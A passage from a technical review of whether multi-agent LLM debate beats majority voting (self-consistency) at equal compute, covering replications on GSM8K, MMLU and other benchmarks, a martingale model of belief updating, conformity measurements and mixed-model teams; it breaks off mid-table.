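With a cap of 500 tokens, all three methods used nearly the whole budget. With a cap of 10,000, debate used three times as many tokens as the single agent, and the ensemble used more than four times as many. The single agent usually finished long before the limit, so raising the cap from 5,000 to 10,000 added only 47 tokens to its average. A group uses more tokens because each agent reasons through the question separately.

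The single agent did at least as well as debate and the ensemble with far fewer tokens, so the unequal token use strengthens its result. If debate had scored higher at the 10,000-token cap, its extra tokens might have been the reason. A stricter test would let the single agent answer three times, using about 3,900 tokens, and take a vote. Token use can also be hard to measure. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's reported thinking tokens did not match its visible reasoning.

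Debate can also fill a model's context window before it reaches the budget cap. Wang and colleagues could not give debate the full budget on Llama 2 70B, because its context window held only about 4,000 tokens.

### Curves instead of single points

A single matched comparison ranks methods at one budget, with one configuration of each. An experimenter can check whether the ranking holds at other budgets by plotting accuracy against compute. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* describes using such plots, with compute measured in arithmetic operations, to find out whether extra sampling from one model beats a single answer from a larger one.

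The Pareto front on such a plot consists of the methods that no other tested method beats on both cost and accuracy. A method below the front is a poor choice at any budget, because some other method costs no more, is at least as accurate, and is better on one of the two. The best choice among the methods on the front may depend on the budget.

Wunderlich and colleagues drew this kind of plot for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Self-consistency levelled off at 68.7% accuracy at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving to 71.4% at the largest budget. A comparison at a single budget would have hidden either that late improvement or the range where self-consistency is the practical choice. Chance can also put a method on the front, especially if the experimenter tries many versions of it. With 1,000 questions, each accuracy in this plot has a 95% margin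 of error of about plus or minus 3 points.

How much the unit matters depends on how much self-consistency gains from extra samples. Switching from calls to total tokens raises the baseline for the three-agent debate from 9 samples to 22. If self-consistency has already levelled off at nine samples, the other 13 add almost nothing, and the result is the same in either unit. In Du and colleagues' votes, going from six answers to 50 added nothing on MMLU but 17 points on arithmetic. On a task like arithmetic, a debate could beat the 9-sample baseline and lose to the 22-sample one.

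## Does debate beat self-consistency when both get the same number of responses?

With the same number of responses, debate usually does not beat self-consistency. Since 2023, researchers have repeated the comparison with larger sets of questions, more debate methods and newer models. Debate normally beats a single answer from the same model, but a vote over the same number of independent answers tends to do as well as debate or better. The few exceptions are mostly small or measured against a weak baseline.

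### The full GSM8K test

In Du and colleagues' original experiment, debate scored four points higher than a majority vote on 100 GSM8K questions, a difference well within the noise. Huang and colleagues reran the experiment with the same prompts and an early 2023 release of GPT-3.5, but used all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set. They measured the debate's accuracy after each round and compared it with votes over three, six and nine independent answers.

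| Responses | Self-consistency (%) | Debate, three agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds) |

Both methods beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%. Debate leads the three-answer vote by 0.7 points, but it trails when the vote gets the same number of responses. The gap is 2.1 points after one round of debate, or about 1.5 standard errors. After two rounds it is 5.2 points, which is 69 questions and nearly four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. The second round of debate added nothing, while three more independent samples added almost three points to the vote.

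This is strong evidence, but only about one debate design with one model on one kind of problem.

### Right answers and better instructions

Huang and colleagues mainly studied self-correction and treated debate as a side question. They found two other flaws in the self-correction literature that can make any kind of revision look useful.

In some experiments, the program checked each answer against the correct one, known as an oracle label, and stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right. This protects correct answers from being changed and gives the model more attempts at the wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, up to two revisions under this rule raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guesses among the four remaining options would have raised the score nearly as much, to 87.9%, because two guesses would fix half of the wrong answers on average.

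On GSM8K, the model's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when oracle labels determined whether it should change its answer, but fell to 74.7% when it had to decide for itself. Its CommonsenseQA score also fell without the labels, to 38.1% after one revision. GPT-4's GSM8K score fell from 95.5% to 89.0% without them. A debate experiment would have the same flaw of relying on the correct answers if it stopped the debate once an agent was right, or counted a question as solved when any agent had solved it.

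The other flaw is a first prompt that leaves out part of the task. In one test, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say that it had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues reran the test, a single call covered 53.0% of the concepts, and self-correction with seven calls covered 61.1%. After they added the missing instruction to the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8%, and self-correction reduced coverage to 75.1%.

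### Can tuning rescue debate?

A debate has more settings than a vote, including the number of agents and rounds, the roles, and how readily the agents agree, so a debate that loses may just have poor settings. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Should we be going MAD?* by running each method in several configurations on GPT-3.5. They compared three debate methods (Du and colleagues' debate, Liang and colleagues' Multi-Persona, and ChatEval) with a single agent, self-consistency and other methods without debate. They used seven sets of questions, three of them medical and the others covering everyday reasoning, trick arithmetic, graduate-level science and chess.

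No method scored highest on all seven sets. The best configuration of each method averaged between 51.0% and 53.9% across them. The single agent averaged 52.3%, slightly more than any of the three debate methods. Medprompt had the highest average. The version tested varies how the question is presented, supplies worked examples and combines the answers without discussion.

These averages overstate every method's accuracy because they use the configuration that did best on the test questions themselves. Smit and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on six of the sets, choosing each method's configuration by its results on two sets and scoring it on a third of the same type. Every method except Multi-Persona beat the average single agent on the medical questions, but only Multi-Persona and self-consistency did on the others. Self-consistency was the only method to beat the average single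 agent on both types of question, and it needed no debate settings.

Tuning did greatly improve one method, Multi-Persona. Its second agent has to oppose the first, which often spoiled a correct answer. Smit and colleagues added an instruction to agree with the other agents a given percentage of the time. On 376 medical exam questions, raising that percentage improved accuracy by about 15 points for Multi-Persona and about 5 for Du and colleagues' debate, but hardly changed it for ChatEval. At 90%, Multi-Persona went from the worst method to the best on MedQA, a larger set of medical exam questions, ahead of Medprompt and self-consistency.

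This result shows that a bad prompt can hide what a debate method is capable of, but it is weaker evidence for debate itself. Agents that agree 90% of the time debate very little, and the 376 questions used for tuning came from MedQA, so tuning and test questions may overlap. The best setting also depended on the task, with more disagreement helping on the trick arithmetic questions, where the obvious answer is wrong. The 90% setting carried over well to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral, an open model. Smit and colleagues reported what each configuration cost but did not give the methods equal budgets.

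Others argue that the standard designs are at fault. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blame the agents' incentives. Agents that compete write misleading messages to win, and agents that seek consensus drop useful disagreements too early. Chen and colleagues' alternative rewards agents for being informative and truthful, and it consistently beat earlier debate methods on tasks such as finding errors. This does not show that it would beat a vote, but the objection has some merit. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most researchers use much the same design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote settles the result. They chose it by convention, not because comparisons had shown it to be best. The replications therefore mostly test the standard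 design.

### One set of scores, three baselines

The largest early retest was first published as *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* in ICLR Blogposts, a series run by the ICLR machine-learning conference. It covers five methods: ChatEval, AgentVerse, and those of Du and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues. The researchers tested each method on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, with up to 500 questions from each benchmark. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

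The table counts how often a debate method scored higher. Five methods and nine benchmarks give 45 comparisons for each model. Self-consistency has only 35 comparisons because the researchers did not apply it to the two programming benchmarks.

| Baseline | Debate higher, GPT-4o-mini | Debate higher, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32 of 45 | 20 of 45 |
| Chain of thought | 6 of 45 | 10 of 45 |
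| Self-consistency | 3 of 35 | 6 of 35 |

With GPT-4o-mini, a paper that reported only the first row could fairly say that debate usually improves on a single agent, but the second row would lead to the opposite conclusion from the same debate scores. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% when it answered directly and 80.7% when told to reason step by step, while Du and colleagues' debate scored 74.7%. Both single-agent methods used only one call.

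The conclusion was the same in a later version of the study, which used four models and about six calls per question for each method. Debate beat a direct answer in 34 of the 45 comparisons on GPT-4o-mini, but no debate method beat chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

The clearest exception is AgentVerse on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. In AgentVerse, one agent assigns expert roles to the others, and a checking step can send a solution back for revision. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 85.4%, compared with 78.0% for chain of thought. The difference is 12 problems, or about 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. There was no sampling baseline, so AgentVerse's extra calls may explain some or all of the difference. With Llama, AgentVerse solved 40.2%, only slightly more than chain of thought and well below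 the 54.1% for a direct answer.

Two of the three wins over self-consistency with GPT-4o-mini were on MATH, where Yin and colleagues' method scored 75.9%, Du and colleagues' debate 75.4% and self-consistency 74.0%. With at most 500 questions, a two-point lead is less than one standard error. The six wins with Llama were all on benchmarks where self-consistency scored below a single chain of thought. Voting over several samples is rarely less accurate on average than using just one of them, so these wins may be due more to a faulty baseline than to debate.

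Some of the worst debate scores also have little to do with debate. AgentVerse scored only 5.5% on GSM8K with Llama because it requires strictly formatted responses and fails when an agent departs from the format. The ICLR Blogposts study used each method's original prompts without searching for better ones. It did test more agents and more rounds, but found no reliable improvement. Compared with a single agent, self-consistency corrected many wrong answers and made few right ones wrong, while the debate methods generally made more right answers wrong.

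### Twenty-three small models in 2026

The broadest recent test, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026), compared debate with matched voting on 23 newer open models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. The researchers chose small models because debate can improve little on a model that already answers nearly every question correctly. Each debate used three copies of a model and two rounds, for nine responses in total, and was compared with SC-9. All methods answered the same 100 questions per task.

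| Task | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | SC-9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single agent on three tasks, while on the fourth, arithmetic, most models were already near 100%. Compared with self-consistency using nine samples (SC-9), debate was statistically indistinguishable on three tasks and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many total tokens. Matching total tokens would have given self-consistency about 30 samples instead of nine.

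The gains over one agent may be somewhat overstated, because the single agent was prompted to double-check its answer. Huang and colleagues had found that this can lower accuracy. As a single agent, one small Llama model scored 17% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In debate it scored 49%. Without that model, the average gain on MMLU falls from 6.6 points to 5.5. The comparison with SC-9 does not depend on the single agent's score.

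Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of debate rounds for ten teams, each combining three different models, and found that almost all the benefit came from the first round. A vote over the initial answers averaged 84.6%. One round of debate raised this to 87.2%, and two, three and four rounds averaged 87.4%, 87.5% and 87.0%. Each round also adds three responses, so sampling more responses without debate might have matched even the first round's gain.

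Empty answers from some models nearly changed the conclusions. As a debate goes on, the earlier answers fill more of the context window, and five models that write long reasoning ran out of room and returned empty final answers, which the program scored as wrong. With one of these models in teams of seven, at least 93% of the final responses were empty on three of the tasks. Averaged over teams of three, five and seven agents, debate at first seemed to lose to matched voting by 1.84 points. After Ferreira and colleagues repeated the affected runs with larger windows, the difference was 0.06 points.

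The other fault favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate led SC-9 by 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Ferreira and colleagues then found that eight models had a limit of 4,096 thinking tokens instead of the intended 40,960. The limit cut off many independent answers mid-reasoning, while debating agents could finish sooner by building on answers they had read. With the full allowance, debate scored 54.3% and SC-9 scored 54.9%.

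A similar fault may remain in their results for MMLU-Pro, where SC-9 led by two points. One of the models with the context problem scored 78% alone, 70% with SC-9 and 53% in debate. Lost or truncated answers could explain these drops.

The equal scores on the main tasks are more convincing than any one of these side tests because they appear across many models. But every model answered the same 100 questions on each task, so adding models does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Ferreira and colleagues also tested assigned personas and mixed-model teams, and neither gave debate a general advantage over matched voting.

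### An equal token limit

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) matched the maximum number of generated tokens, allowing each method 960 per question. A single greedy answer could use all 960, a vote divided them among three answers, and a debate divided them among seven calls. In the debate, two agents each gave an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator then decided. The test used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, on 150 GSM8K questions and 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require the model to combine facts from several passages.

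| Model and dataset | One answer (%) | Vote of three (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral, MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral, GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate scores four points lower than voting on average, although Hu and colleagues write that it "only slightly beats voting on average". It is ahead in two of the four rows. Its large deficit with Llama on GSM8K may partly reflect how the budget was divided, since each debater had only 192 tokens for its first answer and each voter had 320. Debate's lead with Ministral on GSM8K is no better as evidence, because the vote failed when sampling produced garbled arithmetic and missing answers. One greedy answer easily beat both methods there.

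Debate's remaining lead is with Llama on MuSiQue, where it was right on 47 questions that the vote got wrong, and the vote was right on 37 that debate got wrong. A paired comparison uses only these 84 questions. If the methods were equally good, the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of about √84, or 9.2, so a difference of 10 is barely more than one standard error. Under the same limit, the median debate produced 518 tokens and the median vote 26. Because the program also sent the long passages with every call, a debate cost 2.4 times as much as a vote.

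Most of debate's advantage came from the 74 questions on which the three sampled answers all differed. On these, debate corrected 16 answers and made 2 correct answers wrong. On the other 226 questions, it corrected 31 and made 35 wrong. This suggests a policy that would use less compute: sample three answers and start a debate only if they all disagree. The policy scored 1.3 points higher than the best single method with Llama and 1.7 points higher with Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant.

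The comparison on those 74 questions also favors debate. When all three answers differ, there is no majority, so the "vote" just picks one of them. A fairer baseline would draw four more samples, to match the debate's seven calls, and vote again. Hu and colleagues did not test this, so the 14-question gain might come from the extra attempts.

### Open-ended answers, stronger models and tools

Nearly all of these tests use questions with one correct answer that a program can recognise. Ferreira and colleagues' only open-ended task was to write biographies of 40 computer scientists. Other models checked each statement against a reference article. Of the statements the article could confirm or contradict, 54.6% were correct for one agent, 55.6% for debate and 64.6% for nine independent drafts.

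The experimenters measured sampling's large lead in the last figure by pooling the statements from the nine drafts. They did not choose the best draft or merge the drafts into a new biography, so the figure does not describe any text that a user would receive. Pooling makes the measurement steadier but does not make any draft more accurate. Ferreira and colleagues attribute part of the lead over one agent to eight models whose single biographies were unrepresentative. A usable baseline would need a rule for turning nine drafts into one, and the result would depend on how good that rule was.

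There is little evidence on the strongest models. Huang and colleagues ran their debate test only on GPT-3.5, and the best-known model in the ICLR Blogposts study was GPT-4o-mini. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because, they argue, a frontier model has little left to gain. That is true of school mathematics and standard exam questions, but frontier models still make mistakes on research problems and large software projects, where a few extra points of accuracy could be worth the cost.

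These replications also gave the agents no tools. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models corrected programs far more successfully after seeing the results of running them, and checked answers better with search engines and calculators. An agent that runs a test can learn something that no number of extra samples from the same prompt would reveal. If the debating agents had tools, a fair comparison would have to give the single agent the same tools and the same number of calls.

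## Why does voting account for most of the gain?

Voting on the agents' initial answers, before any debate, gives the group most of its advantage over a single agent. When the agents are copies of one model, the debate that follows usually adds little, partly because of how votes combine and partly because of how the models respond to each other.

### What a vote can and cannot do

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each response is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority vote of three is right if all three responses or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p = 0.6, a vote of three is right 64.8% of the time and a vote of nine is right 73.3% of the time. If p = 0.4, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2% for three votes and 26.7% for nine.

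Real tests contain both kinds of question. Suppose the model answers half the questions on a test correctly 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time.

| Chance that one response is right | 1 vote (%) | 3 votes (%) | 5 votes (%) | 9 votes (%) | Limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0 | 89.6 | 94.2 | 98.0 | 100 |
| 60% | 60.0 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 100 |
| 40% | 40.0 | 35.2 | 31.7 | 26.7 | 0 |
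| Half the questions 80%, half 40% | 60.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 50 |

On the mixed test, accuracy rises by three points and then falls. Two extra votes can change the result only when the earlier votes were as close as possible, such as two to one. Going from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1 changes accuracy on a question by C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1), where C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the 2m − 1 votes. The first two extra votes add 9.6 points on the easy questions and subtract 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from five votes to seven adds only 2.5 points on the easy questions, because their votes are rarely close by then, and subtracts 2.8 on the hard ones.

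As the number of votes grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. Once the vote picks that most frequent answer on nearly every question, more samples barely change the score. This would explain why a larger vote raised Du and colleagues' score on arithmetic but not on MMLU.

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 voted on high-school physics questions. More calls helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. The paper's formula for the best number of votes on a two-answer test gives about five for the example above.

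### Five agents, with and without debate

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of a debate's accuracy comes from the vote over its initial answers. They ran groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one kind of debate, each agent read all the others' answers. In another, each read only some of them, and in a third, a central agent combined the answers. Each kind ran for two, three and five rounds.

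On Qwen, voting without debate averaged 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for the best debate setting and 72.1% for a single agent. On Llama, the corresponding averages were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. The vote used five responses, while a two-round debate among five agents takes 15, so debate scored lower despite using more responses.

Several exceptions are not visible in the averages. For each benchmark, the table compares the vote with the best of the nine debate settings, and this choice favours debate.

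| Benchmark | Qwen: vote (%) | Qwen: best debate (%) | Llama: vote (%) | Llama: best debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 80.3 | 81.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 75.7 |
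| HH-RLHF (picking the better of two replies) | 48.7 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 54.0 |

On Qwen, some form of debate leads on five of the seven benchmarks, and the vote's higher average comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. Without those two, the best debate setting averages 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. On Llama, the vote still has the higher average without them. Debate's leads on individual benchmarks are all small for tests of 126 to 300 questions. The largest, on HH-RLHF with Llama, is 13 questions out of 300, on a task where random guessing would score 50%.

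Choi and colleagues also ran three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks. On all four, the vote scored within about a point of the best debate.

The method used to extract final answers can reverse the ranking of voting and debate. Choi and colleagues told each agent to put its answer in a fixed format, and on GSM8K the vote then scored 94.0% and a two-round debate 88.7%. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction method instead, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%. The older method missed many correct answers, and more in the vote than in the debate. Some of debate's reported advantage may therefore come from answers that were easier to parse.

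### Why the average belief does not move

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of debate. In this model, an agent has a positive weight for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. If an agent gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the only wrong answer a weight of 4, its belief in the right answer is 6/10, or 60%.

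To respond, the agent first draws a set of probabilities, one for each answer, from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the agent's weights. It then draws an answer according to those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of each answer equals the agent's belief in it, so this agent answers correctly 60% of the time.

In a debate round, the agent reads m answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If A is its total weight, p its belief in the right answer and c the number of right answers it reads, its new belief is

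p′ = (pA + c) / (A + m).

With three agents, A = 10 and m = 3, so the new belief is (6 + c)/13. It falls to 46% if nobody was right and rises to 69% if everybody was. To find the average, replace c with its expected value. If the agents whose answers it reads have an average belief equal to its own, it can expect to read mp right answers, and

E[p′] = (pA + mp) / (A + m) = p.

In the example, this is (6 + 1.8)/13 = 60%, which is where the agent started. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. A single debate can drift towards the truth or away from it, but over many debates these drifts cancel out.

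The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Agents respond in proportion to their beliefs.
- Agents count every answer equally and ignore the reasoning behind it.
- The agents whose answers an agent reads have, on average, the same belief as the agent itself.

The last assumption holds when identical agents all read one another's answers. It can fail when they are arranged in a line or a ring, because they then don't all read the same answers.

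The theorem is about an agent's average belief, but a debate ends with a vote. In the example, the vote over the three initial answers is right 64.8% of the time. After one round, all three agents share the same updated belief, and a new vote is right 64.6% of the time. That debate used six responses, and a vote over six independent responses, with ties broken at random, would be right 68.3% of the time. New samples add evidence about which answer the LLM favours, whereas in this model of debate the agents only share the evidence they already have. This fits the equal-response replications, in which self-consistency kept improving after debate had levelled off.

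Choi and colleagues also prove that a large enough vote is almost certain to be right if the right answer is the model's most likely one. That condition excludes the hard questions, on which voting lowers accuracy. The guarantee is also weak for small groups. For five agents that are each right 60% of the time, one version guarantees only 9.5% accuracy, while the vote's actual accuracy is 68.3%.

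### How well real debates fit the model

If the model describes real debates, the agents' average accuracy before any vote should stay level from round to round. Qwen's stayed roughly level on several tasks. Between the first and fifth rounds, it went from 79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag, stayed at about 80% on professional medicine, and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA.

On formal logic, however, average accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 44.9%, 42.5%, 41.6% and 40.5%. Under the model, accuracy can drift by chance, but even if every group ended up unanimous, the average would typically move by only about 4.5 points on 126 questions. That is about half the observed fall, so debate itself probably lowered accuracy here, which the model does not predict.

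The largest drops in accuracy seem to come before these figures begin. The paper counts the initial answers as round 0, so round 1 already includes an exchange between agents. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the debating agents averaged 54.0% after round 1. On GSM8K, the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. Llama also lost eight to ten points on both tasks. Choi and colleagues limited every response to 512 tokens, so truncated answers may account for part of the drop. Either way, these were the two tasks where the vote had its large lead over debate on Qwen, and it led mainly because debate made the answers worse.

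### When arguments favour the truth

The martingale result depends on right and wrong answers having equal influence. If agents find correct arguments more convincing, average belief in the right answer rises. In the three-agent example, suppose a right answer adds 2 to its weight and a wrong answer adds 1. The expected belief in the right answer then rises from 60% to 64.4% in one round.

To find out how much such a bias could help, Choi and colleagues tested a version in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen and five rounds, this raised the average score from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the vote's 76.9%. The method can't be used in practice because it requires the right answer in advance, and it still scored below the vote on arithmetic, at 94% against 99%.

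Two other versions use the majority answer in place of the correct answer. In one, an agent that agrees with the previous round's majority keeps its answer. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability. They averaged 75.2% and 75.8% after five rounds, better than ordinary debate but still below the vote. Most of the improvement was on arithmetic and GSM8K, so these rules mainly stopped the debate from making a good initial vote worse.

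Other researchers have looked for ways to bias debate towards the truth without knowing the answer in advance. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that average belief in the correct answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence tracks correctness. More varied initial answers also help, by raising the chance of success at the start. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training improves each agent's private critique of the answers it reads, so that the critique tends to favour the right one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale theorem alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about hidden concepts and prove that it can beat a vote under their assumptions. The two theorems are compatible because they assume different things about what agents learn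 from an exchange.

Some models may already have such a bias. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no upward drift with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain over the initial vote with the newer Qwen3-4B. The paper separates three kinds of questions: those where an initial minority was right and debate recovers its answer, those where nobody was right at first but debate finds the answer, and those where the vote was right but debate changes it to a wrong answer. Debate beats the vote if the gains from the first two kinds exceed the losses from the third.

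At a matched budget, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with a vote over 20 samples. Most of this lead comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, debate averaged 78.3% and the vote 77.5%.

### Taking the peers away

Agents in a debate also get a second chance at the question, which could change their answers even if they read nothing new. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated these effects using teams of ten identical agents, which answered once, revised twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In the second condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in the third, it saw only its own previous answer. The teams made the same number of calls in all three conditions.

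The test used GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less familiar numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult MMLU subjects. The last two columns give the share of right answers that an agent abandoned during debate and the share of wrong answers that it corrected.

| Model and benchmark | Debate (%) | Unrelated text (%) | No peers (%) | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) |
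|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Debate scored below revision without peers in all six rows and used more than twice as many tokens. A single Qwen answer scored only 25.6% on GSM-Hard. Anyone comparing debate with that baseline alone would have credited debate with a 33-point gain, even though teams whose agents never communicated gained 35 points.

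The first row is the most reliable because it covers 1,017 questions, while the others cover 100. Each team answered every question three times, and the paper's significance tests count these runs as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, only revision without peers was right in 5.6% of the runs, and only debate was right in 3.4%. That difference is still about 2.3 standard errors if the three runs of each question count as one.

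Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is the clearest case of harm from debate. At the start, at least one agent had the right answer on 57% of the questions. This share fell to 53% after debate, while revision without peers raised it to 67%. Most of the collapse in an early run on MMLU-Hard came from a fault in the set-up, a limit of 350 tokens per response. Ministral wrote longer responses after reading nine peers' responses, and 82% of its final responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut debate's deficit from 26 points to three.

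### Do identical agents just conform?

Bertalanič and Fortuna blame much of debate's poor performance on agents giving in to the majority, and report "modal sycophancy" of up to 85.5%. That figure overstates the problem, because it appears to count every agent whose answer matches the previous majority, including those that already agreed with it. In the group with the 85.5% figure, 87% of agents had agreed before they read anything. With a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, the measure reached 97% in a round where only 2% of agents changed their answers. Debate helped that model on MMLU-Hard, where it scored 90%, compared with 86% for the initial vote and 87% for revision without peers, although the test had only 100 questions.

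A better measure is how much more agents agree after debate than after revising alone. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, average agreement was 83.5% after debate and 73.0% after revising alone. On MMLU-Hard, it was 90.1% and 81.7%. The agents' answers did converge during debate, but the teams were less accurate.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured conformity more strictly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed and that had complete records, each agent answered again in three separate conditions: with no information about its peers, with their answers, and with their answers and reasoning. Agents changed 37% of their answers even with no peer information, so a study that counted every change as peer influence would greatly overstate that influence.

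Of the answers that agents kept when they could not see their peers' choices, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when they could. These 960 switches corrected 349 wrong answers, replaced 295 right answers with wrong ones, and replaced 316 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Conformity therefore made individual answers slightly more accurate overall.

Reading peers' reasoning did not improve the group's accuracy over reconsidering alone. The initial vote scored 76.22% over all the questions, and a second vote scored 77.35% in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 42.2% to 45.9%, which can happen without improving the vote if agents join a majority that was already right.

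Another experiment by Hao and colleagues suggests that GPT-4o responds more to how many peers give an answer than to whether the answer is correct. They showed an agent the answers of four peers and controlled how many were right. The agent then answered correctly 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. It was rarely right when one peer was correct and the other three shared a wrong answer, but debate would have to correct such cases to beat a vote.

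### Arguing without changing position

More recent models may have the opposite problem and hardly change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates among two or three agents, using models that included GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B. The agents debated 50 survey questions about political and social issues. These questions have no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether a changed answer is better or worse, but it can compare what agents write with the options they choose.

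The instructions strongly affected what the agents wrote, but the agents rarely changed their choices. Agents told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with only 10% to 19% when told to test each other's positions. In two-agent debates, they switched options in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, and across all the debates they ended on their original option in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

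Qian then secretly instructed one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other agent leaned towards disagreement in 76% of its replies, up from 26%, but it changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. These rates can't be compared directly with Hao and colleagues' 37%, because that figure covers only questions on which the agents had disagreed.

Copies of GPT-5.6 did switch options in all 16 sampled turns where they strongly agreed with another copy's criticism. In one debate, an agent switched after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first agent had not considered. Qian argues that such new considerations are rare when every agent has the same prompt and knowledge, and would be more common if agents had different information or tools.

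## Does mixing different models or roles change the result?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how many errors a vote can correct and how much useful information the copies can exchange. Different models may fail on different questions, so a mixed-model team could benefit more. Experiments show some benefit from mixing, mostly when the models are about equally good, and a plain vote is usually enough to get it. Giving copies of one model different roles has helped less.

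### When a weaker voter helps

Suppose a strong model is right on 80% of a set of two-option questions, and its samples always agree with one another. Three votes from this model are still right only 80% of the time. Now replace two of the votes with one each from two weaker models, which are each right with probability q and err independently of the strong model and of each other. The majority is right if the strong model and at least one weaker model are right, or if both weaker models are right and the strong one is wrong. The probability of this is

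0.8 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.2 × q².

| Three votes | Majority right (%) |
|---|---|
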